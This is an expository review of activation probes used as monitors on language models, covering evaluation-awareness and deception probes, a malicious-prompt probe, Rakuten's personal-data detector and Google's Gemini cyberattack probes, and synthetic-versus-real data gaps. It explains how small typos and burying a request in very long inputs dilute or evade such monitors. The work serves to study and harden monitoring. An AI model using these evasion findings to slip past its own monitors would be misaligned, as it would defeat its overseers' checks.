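Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used all four combinations of format and label. The probes were meant to detect whether a language model recognises that a prompt is a test rather than a real request. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova therefore had a language model rewrite chat messages as structured benchmark questions, and added test prompts in conversational form. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B:

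| Prompts | Usual training data | Training data with both formats in each class |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output tracked the format almost perfectly. Prompt length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched prompt lengths across the two training classes. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone, without the benchmark format, had almost no effect.

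Editing introduced an artefact here too, which partly hid the shortcut. Some of the first rewrites accidentally contained answers to the questions, and the usual probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, the probe classified 94–95% as tests.

The second probe's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe could have learned to recognise a single dialogue dataset. All the conversational test prompts are opening lines from that dataset, and the probe was trained on other examples from it. The label is also debatable, since a chat message rewritten as a four-option multiple-choice question looks like a test, and a person might classify it as one.

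### Whether the activations still contain the information

A probe can fail on edited text because the activations now separate the classes along a different direction from the one it learned, or because they separate the classes less well in any direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the original probe's results next to those of probes retrained under each condition. Retraining largely restored performance for Schwarz and Devbunova, which suggests that the direction had changed, unless the retrained probes relied on new shortcuts in their training data.

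In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found evidence of the second for probes that separate true statements from false ones. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to produce sentences like "Much to learn, you still have", and translated statements into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version. These probes separated true from false less well than probes for the original text, even for questions that the model normally answered correctly. In general, the less probable the altered text was under the language model, the worse the probes performed.

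This is especially a problem for truth and deception detectors, because retraining a simple probe on the altered text didn't fully fix it. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their edits, such as random punctuation, are unlikely in normal use. They chose the edits to make the text less like the models' training data, so the size of the losses is weak evidence of how large they would be on ordinary messages.

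Experiments with rewording give mixed results. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe for honesty had an AUROC of almost 1 on questions in their original wording and 0.52–0.59 on reworded versions of held-out questions. The scores were nearly the same for questions with a few words replaced and questions translated into another language and back. Much of the drop may therefore come from something other than the wording, such as the questions being new. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe for correct answers kept an AUROC of 0.926 on unseen questions with reworded answers, but the rewording only added phrases such as "Simply put".

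Rewording can also change which SAE latents are active. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives an example using the sentence "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language". When the sentence is paraphrased, one latent drops from 128th strongest to 155th. A TopK SAE that keeps 128 latents would set that latent to zero, and an SAE probe would lose it as an input. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that adding context or reformatting a prompt changed the set of active latents more than small local edits did. Both papers' results describe latents rather than detector accuracy, but they suggest that SAE probes are exposed to the same kinds of change.

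### Ordinary typing errors

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied smaller edits that are closer to what users type. They replaced one letter in a word with its neighbour on the keyboard and compared the activations before and after. In three models, the typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average but barely changed its length. For comparison, the activations at the end of two unrelated prompts differed by about 35 degrees.

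The effect faded quickly over the following tokens. It fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, probably because later tokens draw on the whole message and one misspelled word is a small part of it. For an activation of length R, a rotation by an angle θ moves it by a distance of

2R sin(θ/2)

When an activation moves, a linear probe's score before the sigmoid can change by at most the distance moved times the length of the probe's weight vector. A 50-degree rotation moves an activation of length R by about 0.85R. Ten tokens after a typo, the average rotation was 4.7 degrees, which moves the activation by only about 0.08R. The actual change in score depends on how much of the movement is along the weight vector.

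Edits near the end of a message therefore matter most to a probe that reads the last token. To test such a probe, David and colleagues combined up to five edits per message:

- a full stop in place of a final question mark
- a typo in the last word
- a typo in an earlier word
- a misplaced capital letter before punctuation
- a final full stop added or removed

Not every edit fits every message, and the edits changed 3.3 characters on average. The probe was trained to detect malicious prompts using Llama-3.1-8B's activations on unedited text from 29 datasets.

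| | Unedited messages | Edited messages |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.9980 | 0.9925 |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | 99.5% | 96.7% |

AUROC fell by only 0.55 points, but at a 1% false alarm rate, the share of malicious messages the probe missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. Most scores hardly moved, but about one malicious message in 20 lost at least 0.49 on the probe's 0-to-1 scale. A message that drops from 0.95 to 0.46 can fall below the strict threshold needed to keep false alarms at 1%, but it may still score higher than nearly all harmless messages, so AUROC barely changes.

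Resetting the threshold does not fully fix the problem, because the scores did not all drop by the same amount. The scores of some malicious messages fell while those of some harmless messages rose, so the two classes overlap more. The 85.4% figure already reflects a threshold reset to give 1% false alarms on edited messages. Even at 5% false alarms, the probe catches a slightly smaller share of edited malicious messages than it caught of unedited ones at 1%.

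A small neural network reading the same token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe, so a more flexible classifier doesn't help. Reading more tokens does. David and colleagues also tried a much harsher test, with a typo in every second word. These are the losses in detection rate at 1% false alarms, in percentage points:

| Tokens the probe uses | Edits mostly near the end | Typo in every second word |
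|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximum over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Any kind of pooling dilutes errors that are in only a few places. If the errors are everywhere, a plain average includes them all, but attention and maximum pooling can give more weight to tokens that still carry a clear signal.

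A probe that reads only one token can avoid most of the damage by reading a later one. David and colleagues added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and retrained the probe to read the end of it. The model processes the added text in a temporary branch, then returns to the end of the user's message to write its reply, so the added text doesn't affect the answer. It delayed a single request by less than 4 milliseconds. The detection rate fell by 0.6 points, from 99.3% on unedited messages to 98.7% on edited ones. When the original probe was instead trained on messages with random typing errors, the loss was 3.7 points.

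The edits rarely changed what the messages meant. A language model judge compared replies to edited and unedited prompts, and found that they addressed the same intent in at least 96% of cases in every group with this bundle of edits. It is less clear how often real messages contain such a combination. David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typos or grammatical errors, but they don't claim that their combination of edits matches any measured group of users. The overall detection rate would drop from 97.4% to about 96.2% if one malicious message in ten had such a combination, and to about 91.4% if half did.

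Unfamiliar datasets reduced detection far more than typing errors did. David and colleagues left one dataset at a time out of training and tested the last-token probe on it. With unedited text and a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe detected an average of 38.9% of malicious prompts across the seven datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts. Applying the probe after the added text raised this average to 47.2%.

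## Two deployed systems: Rakuten and Gemini

Two companies have deployed activation detectors and published accounts of how they built them. Rakuten uses Goodfire's detector to find personal data in messages to its AI agents, and Google uses probes to detect when people ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Goodfire had only synthetic messages to train on and tested its detector on real ones. Google could train partly on real traffic, but it trained its probes on short prompts, and they had to work on inputs of up to a million tokens.

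### How Rakuten's detector works

Rakuten's customers write to its agents in English and Japanese, and their messages can contain names, home addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. The detector finds these so Rakuten can remove them before passing the message on. One purpose is to keep personal data from reaching the companies that supply the language models, according to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*. The detector checks every message, so it has to be cheap to run. Missing personal data is worse than flagging a harmless word.

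The detector processes a message in five steps:

1. It splits the message into chunks of at most 128 tokens.
2. Llama-3.1-8B reads each chunk. This model only supplies activations, while a different model answers the customer.
3. The detector takes each token's activation at the end of layer 12, which has 4,096 numbers.
4. An SAE encoder converts the activation into 32,768 latents, eight for each number in the activation.
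5. A classifier uses the latents to label the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number or an email address, or as none of these.

In tests, neighbouring chunks shared 32 tokens, so an address cut off at the end of one chunk could appear whole in the next. Splitting the text also keeps the inputs similar in length. Goodfire notes that activations grow as the context gets longer, which can make it hard for a probe to work on texts of a different length.

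Google's probes use activations that the monitored model has already computed. Rakuten's detector runs an additional model on every message, but this still costs much less than asking a large language model to find the personal data. Goodfire estimates that its probe costs about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. In its customer story, Goodfire gives the smallest saving as 15-fold rather than tenfold.

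Goodfire trained the SAE on web text in English and Japanese, then froze it and trained the classifier entirely on synthetic messages. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether latent 5,012 is above 0.3. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and XGBoost, which builds its trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The random forest worked best on latents, and XGBoost on raw activations.

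### Results on synthetic and real messages

Goodfire compared the SAE probe with dense probes that used either XGBoost or a random forest. It also trained two attention probes, one on raw activations and one on latents, and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's own weights, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged. All of these detectors learned from synthetic data, and Goodfire tested them on three sets of English and Japanese messages:

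| Test set | Contents | Difference from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | Synthetic messages | None intended |
| Partly matched | A mix of the same synthetic messages and others designed to resemble Rakuten's traffic | Formatting and the proportions of each type of personal data |
| Real | Messages from Rakuten's production system | More varied formats and lengths, and different proportions |

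The scores count whole items, such as a full address, rather than tokens. An exact match requires the detector to mark exactly the tokens that belong to the item. A partial match requires it to mark at least half of them, and counts even if the detector assigns them to the wrong type of personal data. If the detector marks nine of an address's ten tokens, that counts only as a partial match.

Partial match and exact match are both imperfect measures of how well a filter works. A detector could score a partial match and still leave half of an address visible. A detector that marks the whole address and the comma after it fails the exact match, even though it leaves none of the address visible.

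On real messages, the SAE probe found more of the personal data than any other probe, and its accuracy dropped less than theirs from synthetic to real messages. The attention probes did better than the dense ones but worse than the SAE probe, although Goodfire had tried many settings and several variants. DeBERTa equalled the SAE probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones.

DeBERTa learned from synthetic text without using Llama's activations or the SAE, yet handled real messages at least as well as the SAE probe. The synthetic messages therefore contained enough information to train a detector that works on real data. The dense probes' losses probably come partly from what those probes learned from the messages, not only from flaws in the messages.

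Goodfire prefers probes to fine-tuning partly because they are easier to extend. Once Llama-3.1-8B is processing every message, adding a probe for another kind of information takes almost no extra compute and doesn't affect the existing probes. Extending DeBERTa would require either retraining it, which could make it worse at its current task, or running a second model. SAE latents should also make it easier to check whether a probe relies on shortcuts. Goodfire describes the latents its probe uses as very interpretable, but it hasn't published its analysis of them.

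### Why the SAE probe might have done better

The result surprised Goodfire because Kantamneni et al. and Smith et al. had found that SAE probes usually did no better than dense probes and often transferred worse. Goodfire offers several possible explanations.

The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier experiments. This can't be the whole explanation, because the SAE probe also beat the dense probe on familiar synthetic data when the messages were in Japanese or a mixture of languages.

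The SAE's smaller size may also have helped. Goodfire's SAE has eight latents for each number in the activation, compared with 32 in most earlier work. A larger SAE may have narrower latents, some of which never become active in a small synthetic training set. A separate experiment on Japanese is slight evidence against this explanation, because its SAE had 32 latents per number and the SAE probe still beat the dense probe. But that experiment used only familiar data, and Goodfire's explanation concerns unfamiliar data.

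Rakuten's task may also suit SAEs. Detecting whether a token belongs to a phone number is a narrow task, unlike detecting harmful intent, and a few latents could be enough for it. Goodfire contrasts its approach with earlier work that took each latent's maximum activation over the prompt, though Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used the last token.

Language is the explanation with the most direct support. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't officially support Japanese, and on English messages alone the SAE probe did not beat the dense probe. Goodfire had also trained the SAE on Japanese text, which may have prevented a failure like that of the "living room" latent in French. However, language wasn't the only difference. Goodfire used a different SAE for each language, and the Japanese experiment also used a different version of Llama-3.1-8B.

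### Limits of the Rakuten evidence

The choice of classifier may explain part of the dense probes' weakness. A decision tree normally splits on one input at a time. This suits SAE latents, because a single latent may respond to phone numbers, but in raw activations the same information may be spread over many coordinates. Suppose a phone number raises each of 400 coordinates by 0.1, and each coordinate also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A linear probe can add up the coordinates, and their sum rises by 40 with a standard deviation of 20, a useful shift of two standard deviations. A tree that splits on one coordinate at a time has only a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation to use at each split.

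Goodfire also reports a dense probe with a random forest, so that both kinds of probe use the same classifier, but the comparison still favors latents if random forests suit them better. A linear dense probe would be a more informative comparison, because that kind of probe transferred so well in Smith and colleagues' experiment. Goodfire tried logistic regression but doesn't report its results on real messages. It also doesn't say which data it used to choose among the classifiers. If it used synthetic data, XGBoost could have scored best by learning patterns that don't occur in real messages.

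The attention probe on latents did worse than the random forest on latents, so using an SAE was not enough for good transfer. This is further evidence that the classifier matters, but the attention probes were also trained differently. Goodfire gave rare types of personal data extra weight when training them but not the other probes.

The SAE probe also generally did better than the dense probe, including in English, when Goodfire changed between 1% and 50% of the training labels to the wrong type of personal data. But this experiment has the same weakness, because nearly all its probes used random forests.

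Whoever made the partly matched test set had to know the formats and proportions in Rakuten's traffic. Goodfire writes that it had no access to production data, so this knowledge presumably came from Rakuten. Using it for testing is reasonable, but if Goodfire also used the test set to choose between probes, knowledge of the real traffic influenced its choice. A developer without that knowledge might get worse results.

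The SAE probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 of 96%, while the same model reached 51% when Goodfire prompted it to find the personal data. Goodfire does not say which of the three test sets it used for this comparison. If it used the synthetic one, the 96% is not evidence of accuracy on real messages. Some of the difference also comes from the labelled examples, which were used to train the probe but not the prompted model.

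Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and its employees wrote the report with Rakuten employees. The real messages are private, so outsiders can't repeat the main test. The report doesn't state how many real messages there were or who labelled them, and it gives most of the results only in charts. The report is good evidence that a detector trained on synthetic messages can be useful on real ones, since both the SAE probe and DeBERTa were, but it is weaker evidence that SAE latents are better for this.

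Goodfire's staff seem to have a more mixed view of SAEs. The notes to Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with two Goodfire employees, list personal data among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations. This would fit the English-only result.

### The data behind Gemini's probes

Google's probes monitor the prompts that users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each probe gives the whole prompt one score, and a high score means the user is probably asking for help with a cyberattack. These requests are difficult to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, like those in Schwarz's pairs. Kramár and colleagues describe the experiments that informed the deployed probes, and their results come from assembled datasets rather than live monitoring.

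| Data | Source | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Real coding and chat traffic with personal details removed, plus data from Gemini's own training | Training, validation, test |
| Harmless security questions | Chosen and labelled by security experts | Training, test |
| Harmless security conversations | Synthetic | Training, test |
| Short attack requests | Chosen and labelled by security experts | Training, validation, test |
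| Attacks spread over a conversation | Synthetic | Training, test |
| Harmless long inputs | Real coding requests combined with large amounts of code | Test |
| Long inputs with an attack | Attack requests combined with large amounts of code | Test |
| Disguised attacks | Attack requests altered to avoid detection | Test |

The ordinary training prompts include random traffic from one Google product. For validation and testing, Kramár and colleagues used traffic from a different product, with coding prompts excluded from validation and used exclusively for testing. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of the test prompts. This is a fairly demanding test of false alarms because the threshold came from another kind of conversation. There is no matching figure for the product that supplied the training traffic, so the effect of changing products is unknown.

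The harmless training prompts include real users' messages, while experts chose the short attacks, so a probe could learn to recognise a prompt's source instead of an attack. Experts also chose the harmless security questions, so results on those questions can help test for this. The selected probe flagged 6.71% of them and missed 8.58% of the short attacks, so it can't have relied mainly on the source. But it flagged the security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts.

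### Why averaging fails on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues' long inputs contained more than 900,000 tokens on average. Probes that had learned only from short prompts gave very different results on them, depending on how they pooled the tokens:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
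| Attention over all tokens | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax, highest score from each head | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention within short windows (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The mean fails because the attack is a tiny part of the input. Suppose that m of a prompt's n tokens belong to an attack and score +a before the sigmoid, while the others score −b. The mean score is then:

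−b + (a + b) × m/n

With a = 6 and b = 2, the mean is above zero only if the attack makes up more than a quarter of the prompt. A 30-token attack in a 100-token prompt gives a mean of +0.4. The same attack in a 900,000-token prompt gives −1.9997, compared with −2 for a prompt without an attack. Ordinary variation between prompts would hide such a small difference.

An attention probe can give the attack tokens more weight, but the other tokens can still outweigh them in a long enough prompt. Suppose each attack token gets 148 times as much weight as a non-attack token. In the 100-token prompt, the attack gets 98% of the total weight and the score is +5.9. In the 900,000-token prompt, it gets only 0.5% and the score is −1.96. Each attack token would need about 30,000 times as much weight as a non-attack token for the attack to get half the total. Training on short prompts does little to produce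 such extreme weights, because much smaller ones already work on those prompts.

In Kramár and colleagues' main results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long inputs and missed most of the attacks, as expected from dilution. This doesn't match their explanation that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs.

Taking the highest token score avoids dilution, because harmless tokens can't lower a maximum. But every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a probability q of exceeding the threshold, the probability of a false alarm for n tokens is:

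1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is one in a million, this is 0.01% for a 100-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. Tokens in real text aren't independent, but the risk still tends to grow with length.

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe passes each activation through a small neural network, then several "heads" score every token differently. The probe adds the highest score from each head. The version in the table missed almost no long attacks but flagged 7.76% of harmless long inputs. Another version with 20 heads flagged 82.14%. The moving-average probe, an earlier proposal, gives half the weight to the current token and half to the running average, then takes the highest value. It also caught most long attacks but flagged 75.41% of the harmless security conversations.

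The selected probe combines attention with the rolling means that McKenzie and colleagues tested. It calculates an attention-weighted average for every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. Text outside the window doesn't dilute the signal from an attack, however long the input is. A single odd token raises the score less than it would with a plain maximum, because its neighbours usually pull the average down. This reduces false alarms, but longer inputs are still more likely to trigger one because they contain more windows.

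The balance between missed attacks and false alarms also depends on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues first chose the threshold by giving missed attacks a fifth of the weight they later used. With that original weighting, the same design missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of harmless long inputs.

### Training on long inputs instead

Changing the training data can also solve the problem. When Kramár and colleagues trained the ordinary attention probe on long inputs as well as short ones, it missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of harmless long inputs. The probe's design was therefore capable of finding the attacks, and the original version failed because training on short prompts had not produced the weights it needed.

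Training on long inputs took 22 times as many computing resources. Although the probe is small, the activations it reads take up a lot of memory. In a model with 8,192 numbers per activation, stored at two bytes each, one layer's activations for a million-token input take up about 16 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues couldn't fit the full set of long inputs into their processors' fast memory, so they had to keep moving data in and out. The selected probe had a similar overall error without needing these extra resources.

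Tests on familiar data would not have revealed the need for either solution. Attention probes were among the best designs on public classification tasks without a shift, and even the mean linear probe missed only 13.69% of short attacks. An overall score can also hide the failure. Kramár and colleagues combine all the error rates into a weighted average that emphasises false alarms on ordinary prompts, and the mean linear probe's average was 6.18% even though it missed nearly every long attack.

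Validation error only roughly predicted performance after the shift. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, but another version often did much better on the test data. Still, the choice of design mattered far more than the choice of starting point.

The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the better versions, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. It found designs that also take maxima over tokens. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long inputs. The search used some long inputs to compare designs, so this result isn't independent evidence that maxima transfer from short prompts alone.

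### How realistic the long inputs were

Kramár and colleagues constructed the long inputs artificially. For harmless inputs, they took a real coding request, had Gemini recall public code collections on related subjects, and placed the code before or after the request. They made the attacks similarly, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last code collection. Since both classes contain long passages of code, the padding alone shouldn't reveal the label, but it might still help a detector if the code around attacks is more often about security.

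These inputs test whether a probe can find a short, self-contained request in a large amount of harmless text. In a real attack, the evidence could be spread throughout the input. A user might upload a large program and ask Gemini to fix a bug, and only the program as a whole would reveal that it was malware. A window of ten tokens could miss this. Attacks that develop over a conversation are a closer comparison, though they are much shorter. The selected probe missed 26.25% of them. Its training set of 3,175 examples included only 41 such attacks.

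The number of long attacks is also small. The team made 2,147, but most used requests that overlapped with the training data, and removing these left 436. Nearly all the miss rates in the main results are exact multiples of 1/231, so the team probably tested on 231 inputs, of which the selected probe missed seven. With so few inputs, the probe's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 6%. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference from the mean probe, which would have missed 229.

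It isn't clear whether long inputs influenced the thresholds. Kramár and colleagues' overview lists them as test data only, but an appendix lists 202 harmless long inputs and 429 long attacks as validation data. The researchers also chose their preferred design after comparing test results, which may make its score slightly too favourable.

Neither the probes nor the language models came close to reliably stopping people who deliberately disguise their attacks.

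### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04% when Kramár and colleagues asked it to classify the prompts directly, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. But the probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. A cascade combines the two by using two thresholds, t₁ and t₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below t₁, the cascade treats the prompt as harmless.
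- If the score is at or above t₂, it treats the prompt as an attack.
- If the score is between them, the language model decides.

McKenzie and colleagues suggested using a larger model to check everything a probe flags. Google's cascade instead uses the probe's decision when the score is very high and sends only uncertain cases to the language model.

Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of the probe and Flash could have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. In one of their main comparisons, sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either classifier alone. Combining them can help because they make different mistakes. For instance, Flash flagged 14.09% of the harmless security questions, about twice the probe's rate, so sending it more prompts than necessary can increase the error. The uncertainty ranges for most of the cascades overlap,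 so their exact ranking is unreliable.

A cascade can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. In the earlier calculation, the mean probe gives a long attack a score of −1.9997 and a harmless prompt −2. A lower threshold that dismisses the harmless prompt without calling Flash would, in practice, dismiss the attack too. Distribution shift is especially dangerous when it causes errors like this, because they can't be detected from the probe's scores. Better pooling reduces that risk in long inputs by raising the scores of hidden attacks, so that the cascade either flags them or sends them to Flash.

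### How the two cases compare

| | Rakuten | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Real data used in training | None | Ordinary traffic with personal details removed |
| What the detector labels | Each token | The whole prompt |
| What the classifier reads | SAE latents | Raw activations |
| Source of the activations | A separate model | The monitored model |
| Length of text processed at once | Up to 128 tokens | Up to about a million tokens |
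| Error the developer most wants to avoid | Missed personal data | False alarms on ordinary prompts |

The use of an SAE probe in one system and dense probes in the other isn't conflicting evidence. Kramár and colleagues didn't include an SAE probe in their comparison, and Goodfire didn't test dense probes with Google's pooling methods. The tasks also differ too much to compare the two systems' scores usefully.

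Labelling individual tokens avoids much of the difficulty that Google faced. Each token in a phone number gets its own label, so harmless text around the number can't dilute the signal as it would in an average. Token labels also provide more detailed training, because a synthetic message can have a label for every word. An attack prompt has one label for the whole text, so the probe has to learn which words matter.

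Google couldn't simply copy Rakuten's method of splitting messages into chunks. A 900,000-token input would produce more than 7,000 chunks of 128 tokens, and each could trigger a false alarm. The model would also process each chunk without the rest of the input as context. That context matters more for judging why somebody wants a piece of code than for recognising an email address.

Access to real data affected what each company could measure. Google could measure false alarms on real short prompts, but its attacks were examples that experts chose or the team constructed, so the results don't show how many attacks by actual users the probes would miss. Goodfire had no real personal data for training, but its final test measured how much of the personal data in real messages the detector found.

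## Measuring the gap when real data are scarce or restricted

To measure how much worse a detector does on real messages than on synthetic ones, somebody has to run it on real messages, but privacy law, contracts and company policy limit who can do that. A developer who can't see the data can still ask the data holder to run the test, or work with redacted text, a small labelled sample or unlabelled messages.

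### What the law restricts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any identifiable person, which includes most customer messages that contain a name or address. Its purpose limitation and data minimisation rules allow a company to test a detector on real messages only if the test is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them, such as answering customers, and uses no more data than necessary. The company also needs a legal basis for the test. Checking a privacy filter for the same customers probably meets these conditions more easily than training a product for other clients.

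Data on health, ethnicity, religion and a few other "special categories" need an additional justification, but can still be used for research. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, tested detectors of personal data on real patient notes from a Belgian hospital and a general practice. They relied on the GDPR's provisions for legitimate interests and scientific research, and an ethics committee waived the requirement for each patient's consent.

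The EU's AI Act narrowly permits the use of special categories of data to detect and correct bias. Article 10(5) originally gave this permission to providers of high-risk AI systems, and van Bekkum analysed that version in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to set out the permission in a new Article 4a and extend it to other AI systems and to the organisations that deploy them. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

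Under the amended text, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), an organisation can use special categories of data only if synthetic, anonymised or other data would not be enough to deal with the bias. It has to restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Article 4a is therefore little help with an ordinary accuracy test. It could cover checking whether a detector misses more personal data in messages from one ethnic group than from another, but not counting how many phone numbers it finds. Phone numbers aren't a special category, so the GDPR's general rules apply to them. The condition about other parties also seems to rule out sending the data to an outside developer. However, a measured gap between performance on synthetic and real data could help an organisation show that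 synthetic data aren't enough.

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how hospitals, insurers and their contractors use patient records. The restrictions don't apply to de-identified records. A hospital can de-identify a record by removing 18 types of identifier, as long as it knows of no way to identify the patient from what remains. It can also have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

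None of these rules is a general ban on testing with real data, and organisations often avoid it for other reasons. HIPAA doesn't cover veterinary records, for example, but ethical and institutional requirements still limit their use (Brundage, 2026, *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification*). Rakuten preferred not to train on its customers' personal data, while Google used real traffic after removing personal details. Other firms may worry about leaks, bad publicity or the cost of a legal review. A firm that has promised its customers not to reuse their messages may be legally bound by that promise. A developer should therefore ask whether the obstacle is a law, a contract or a policy, since a policy against sharing data may still allow a test on the company's own computers.

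### The gap in clinical notes

Some of the clearest measurements of the gap come from clinical notes, because researchers have long needed to remove personal data from them. The detectors in these studies are small language models fine-tuned to mark identifiers, like the DeBERTa model in Goodfire's test, so the results are only indirect evidence about probes.

Hellemans and colleagues trained two detectors of the same design on Dutch notes. One learned from 4,470 real hospital notes and the other from synthetic notes that contained no real patient data. The table gives the share of identifying characters that each detector found:

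| Test notes | Trained on synthetic notes | Trained on hospital notes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 synthetic notes | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| 300 real hospital notes | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| 100 real general practice notes | 90.3% | 87.0% |

The detector trained on synthetic data missed 0.2% of identifying characters in synthetic notes, 3.9% in hospital notes and 9.7% in general practice notes. Its mistaken removal of harmless text also rose, from 0.28% in synthetic notes to 1.22% in general practice notes. Synthetic training cannot explain all of the loss in general practice, because the hospital-trained detector did even worse there. One physician labelled both the synthetic and the general practice notes, so differences in labelling may also have contributed.

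The detector that performed better at the hospital performed worse at the general practice. A developer who had tested them only at the hospital would have chosen the wrong one for the general practice. Real data differ between organisations, so a test on one organisation's records may not predict performance on another's.

The gap can also be much larger. In *Measuring the gap*, Cornelius and Rinaldi (2026) trained a separate detector for each type of personal data, using up to 20,000 synthetic text fragments. They tested the detectors on more fragments of the same kind and on i2b2, a standard collection of US clinical notes. These are F1 scores for the largest training set:

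| Type of personal data | Synthetic fragments | i2b2 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.997 | 0.027 |
| Contact details | 0.998 | 0.103 |
| Date | 0.945 | 0.430 |
| Person | 0.875 | 0.304 |

The synthetic fragments were two or three sentences long, while the i2b2 notes averaged about 860 tokens. The scoring was also strict, since a detector had to mark an item's exact boundaries. Synthetic training alone doesn't explain the failure, because detectors trained on a different synthetic dataset scored higher on the i2b2 notes (0.361 on addresses and 0.644 on people) than detectors trained on real legal documents (0.225 and 0.241).

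*Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (Lehmann and Werthebach, 2026) reports a smaller loss. A detector trained on synthetic German discharge letters had an F1 of 99.7% on other letters from the same generator. On 63 letters that medical experts had written to resemble real ones, its F1 was 89% and it found 84% of the identifying characters. Results on real patients' letters could differ again.

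These detectors all did very well on at least some types of personal data in their own synthetic tests, but on other data the drop in performance ranged from a few percentage points to almost complete failure. A developer therefore can't predict a detector's score on real data by subtracting a fixed amount from its synthetic score.

The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Brundage trained detectors on a fixed number of veterinary notes, replacing more and more of the real notes with synthetic ones. On 3,750 real test notes, F1 fell only from 0.847 to 0.820 as the share of real training notes dropped from 100% to 5%. But the share of test notes with at least one missed identifier rose from 3.64% to 5.45%. Only 1,085 of the test notes contained any identifiers, and among those the rate rose from about 13% to 19%. For an organisation that wants to release whole notes, the rate of notes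 with a missed identifier is more useful than F1, because one missed name can identify the owner.

### Letting the data holder run the test

A developer can send the detector to the organisation that holds the data and receive only the results. Hellemans and colleagues kept the hospital's notes in the hospital's own secure computing environment. They ran the general practice test on a separate, isolated machine and shared only the overall results with the practice. For an activation detector, the data holder also has to run the language model that produces the activations. This is practical with an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B, which Rakuten's detector uses.

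The main weakness is that the developer can't read the mistakes. If the detector misses 10% of addresses, the cause might be an unfamiliar format, a splitting error or a disagreement about what counts as an address. More detailed totals can help. Hellemans and colleagues' hospital-trained detector wrongly removed 1,236 characters, 353 from entirely false detections and 883 from the edges of real identifiers, where it removed too much. A developer who saw only these three numbers would know to work on the boundaries first.

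More detailed totals also reveal more about individuals. If a test set contains only one patient with a rare occupation, the total for that occupation reveals that patient's result. Someone could also learn about a single message by comparing totals from two test sets that differ only by that message. The data holder can reduce these risks by fixing the categories in advance and withholding results for very small groups.

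Repeated tests also inflate scores. If a developer submits 50 versions of a detector and keeps the best, that version's score will be too favourable, even though the developer has never seen any of the messages. The data holder should set aside some messages for a single final test.

### Testing on redacted messages

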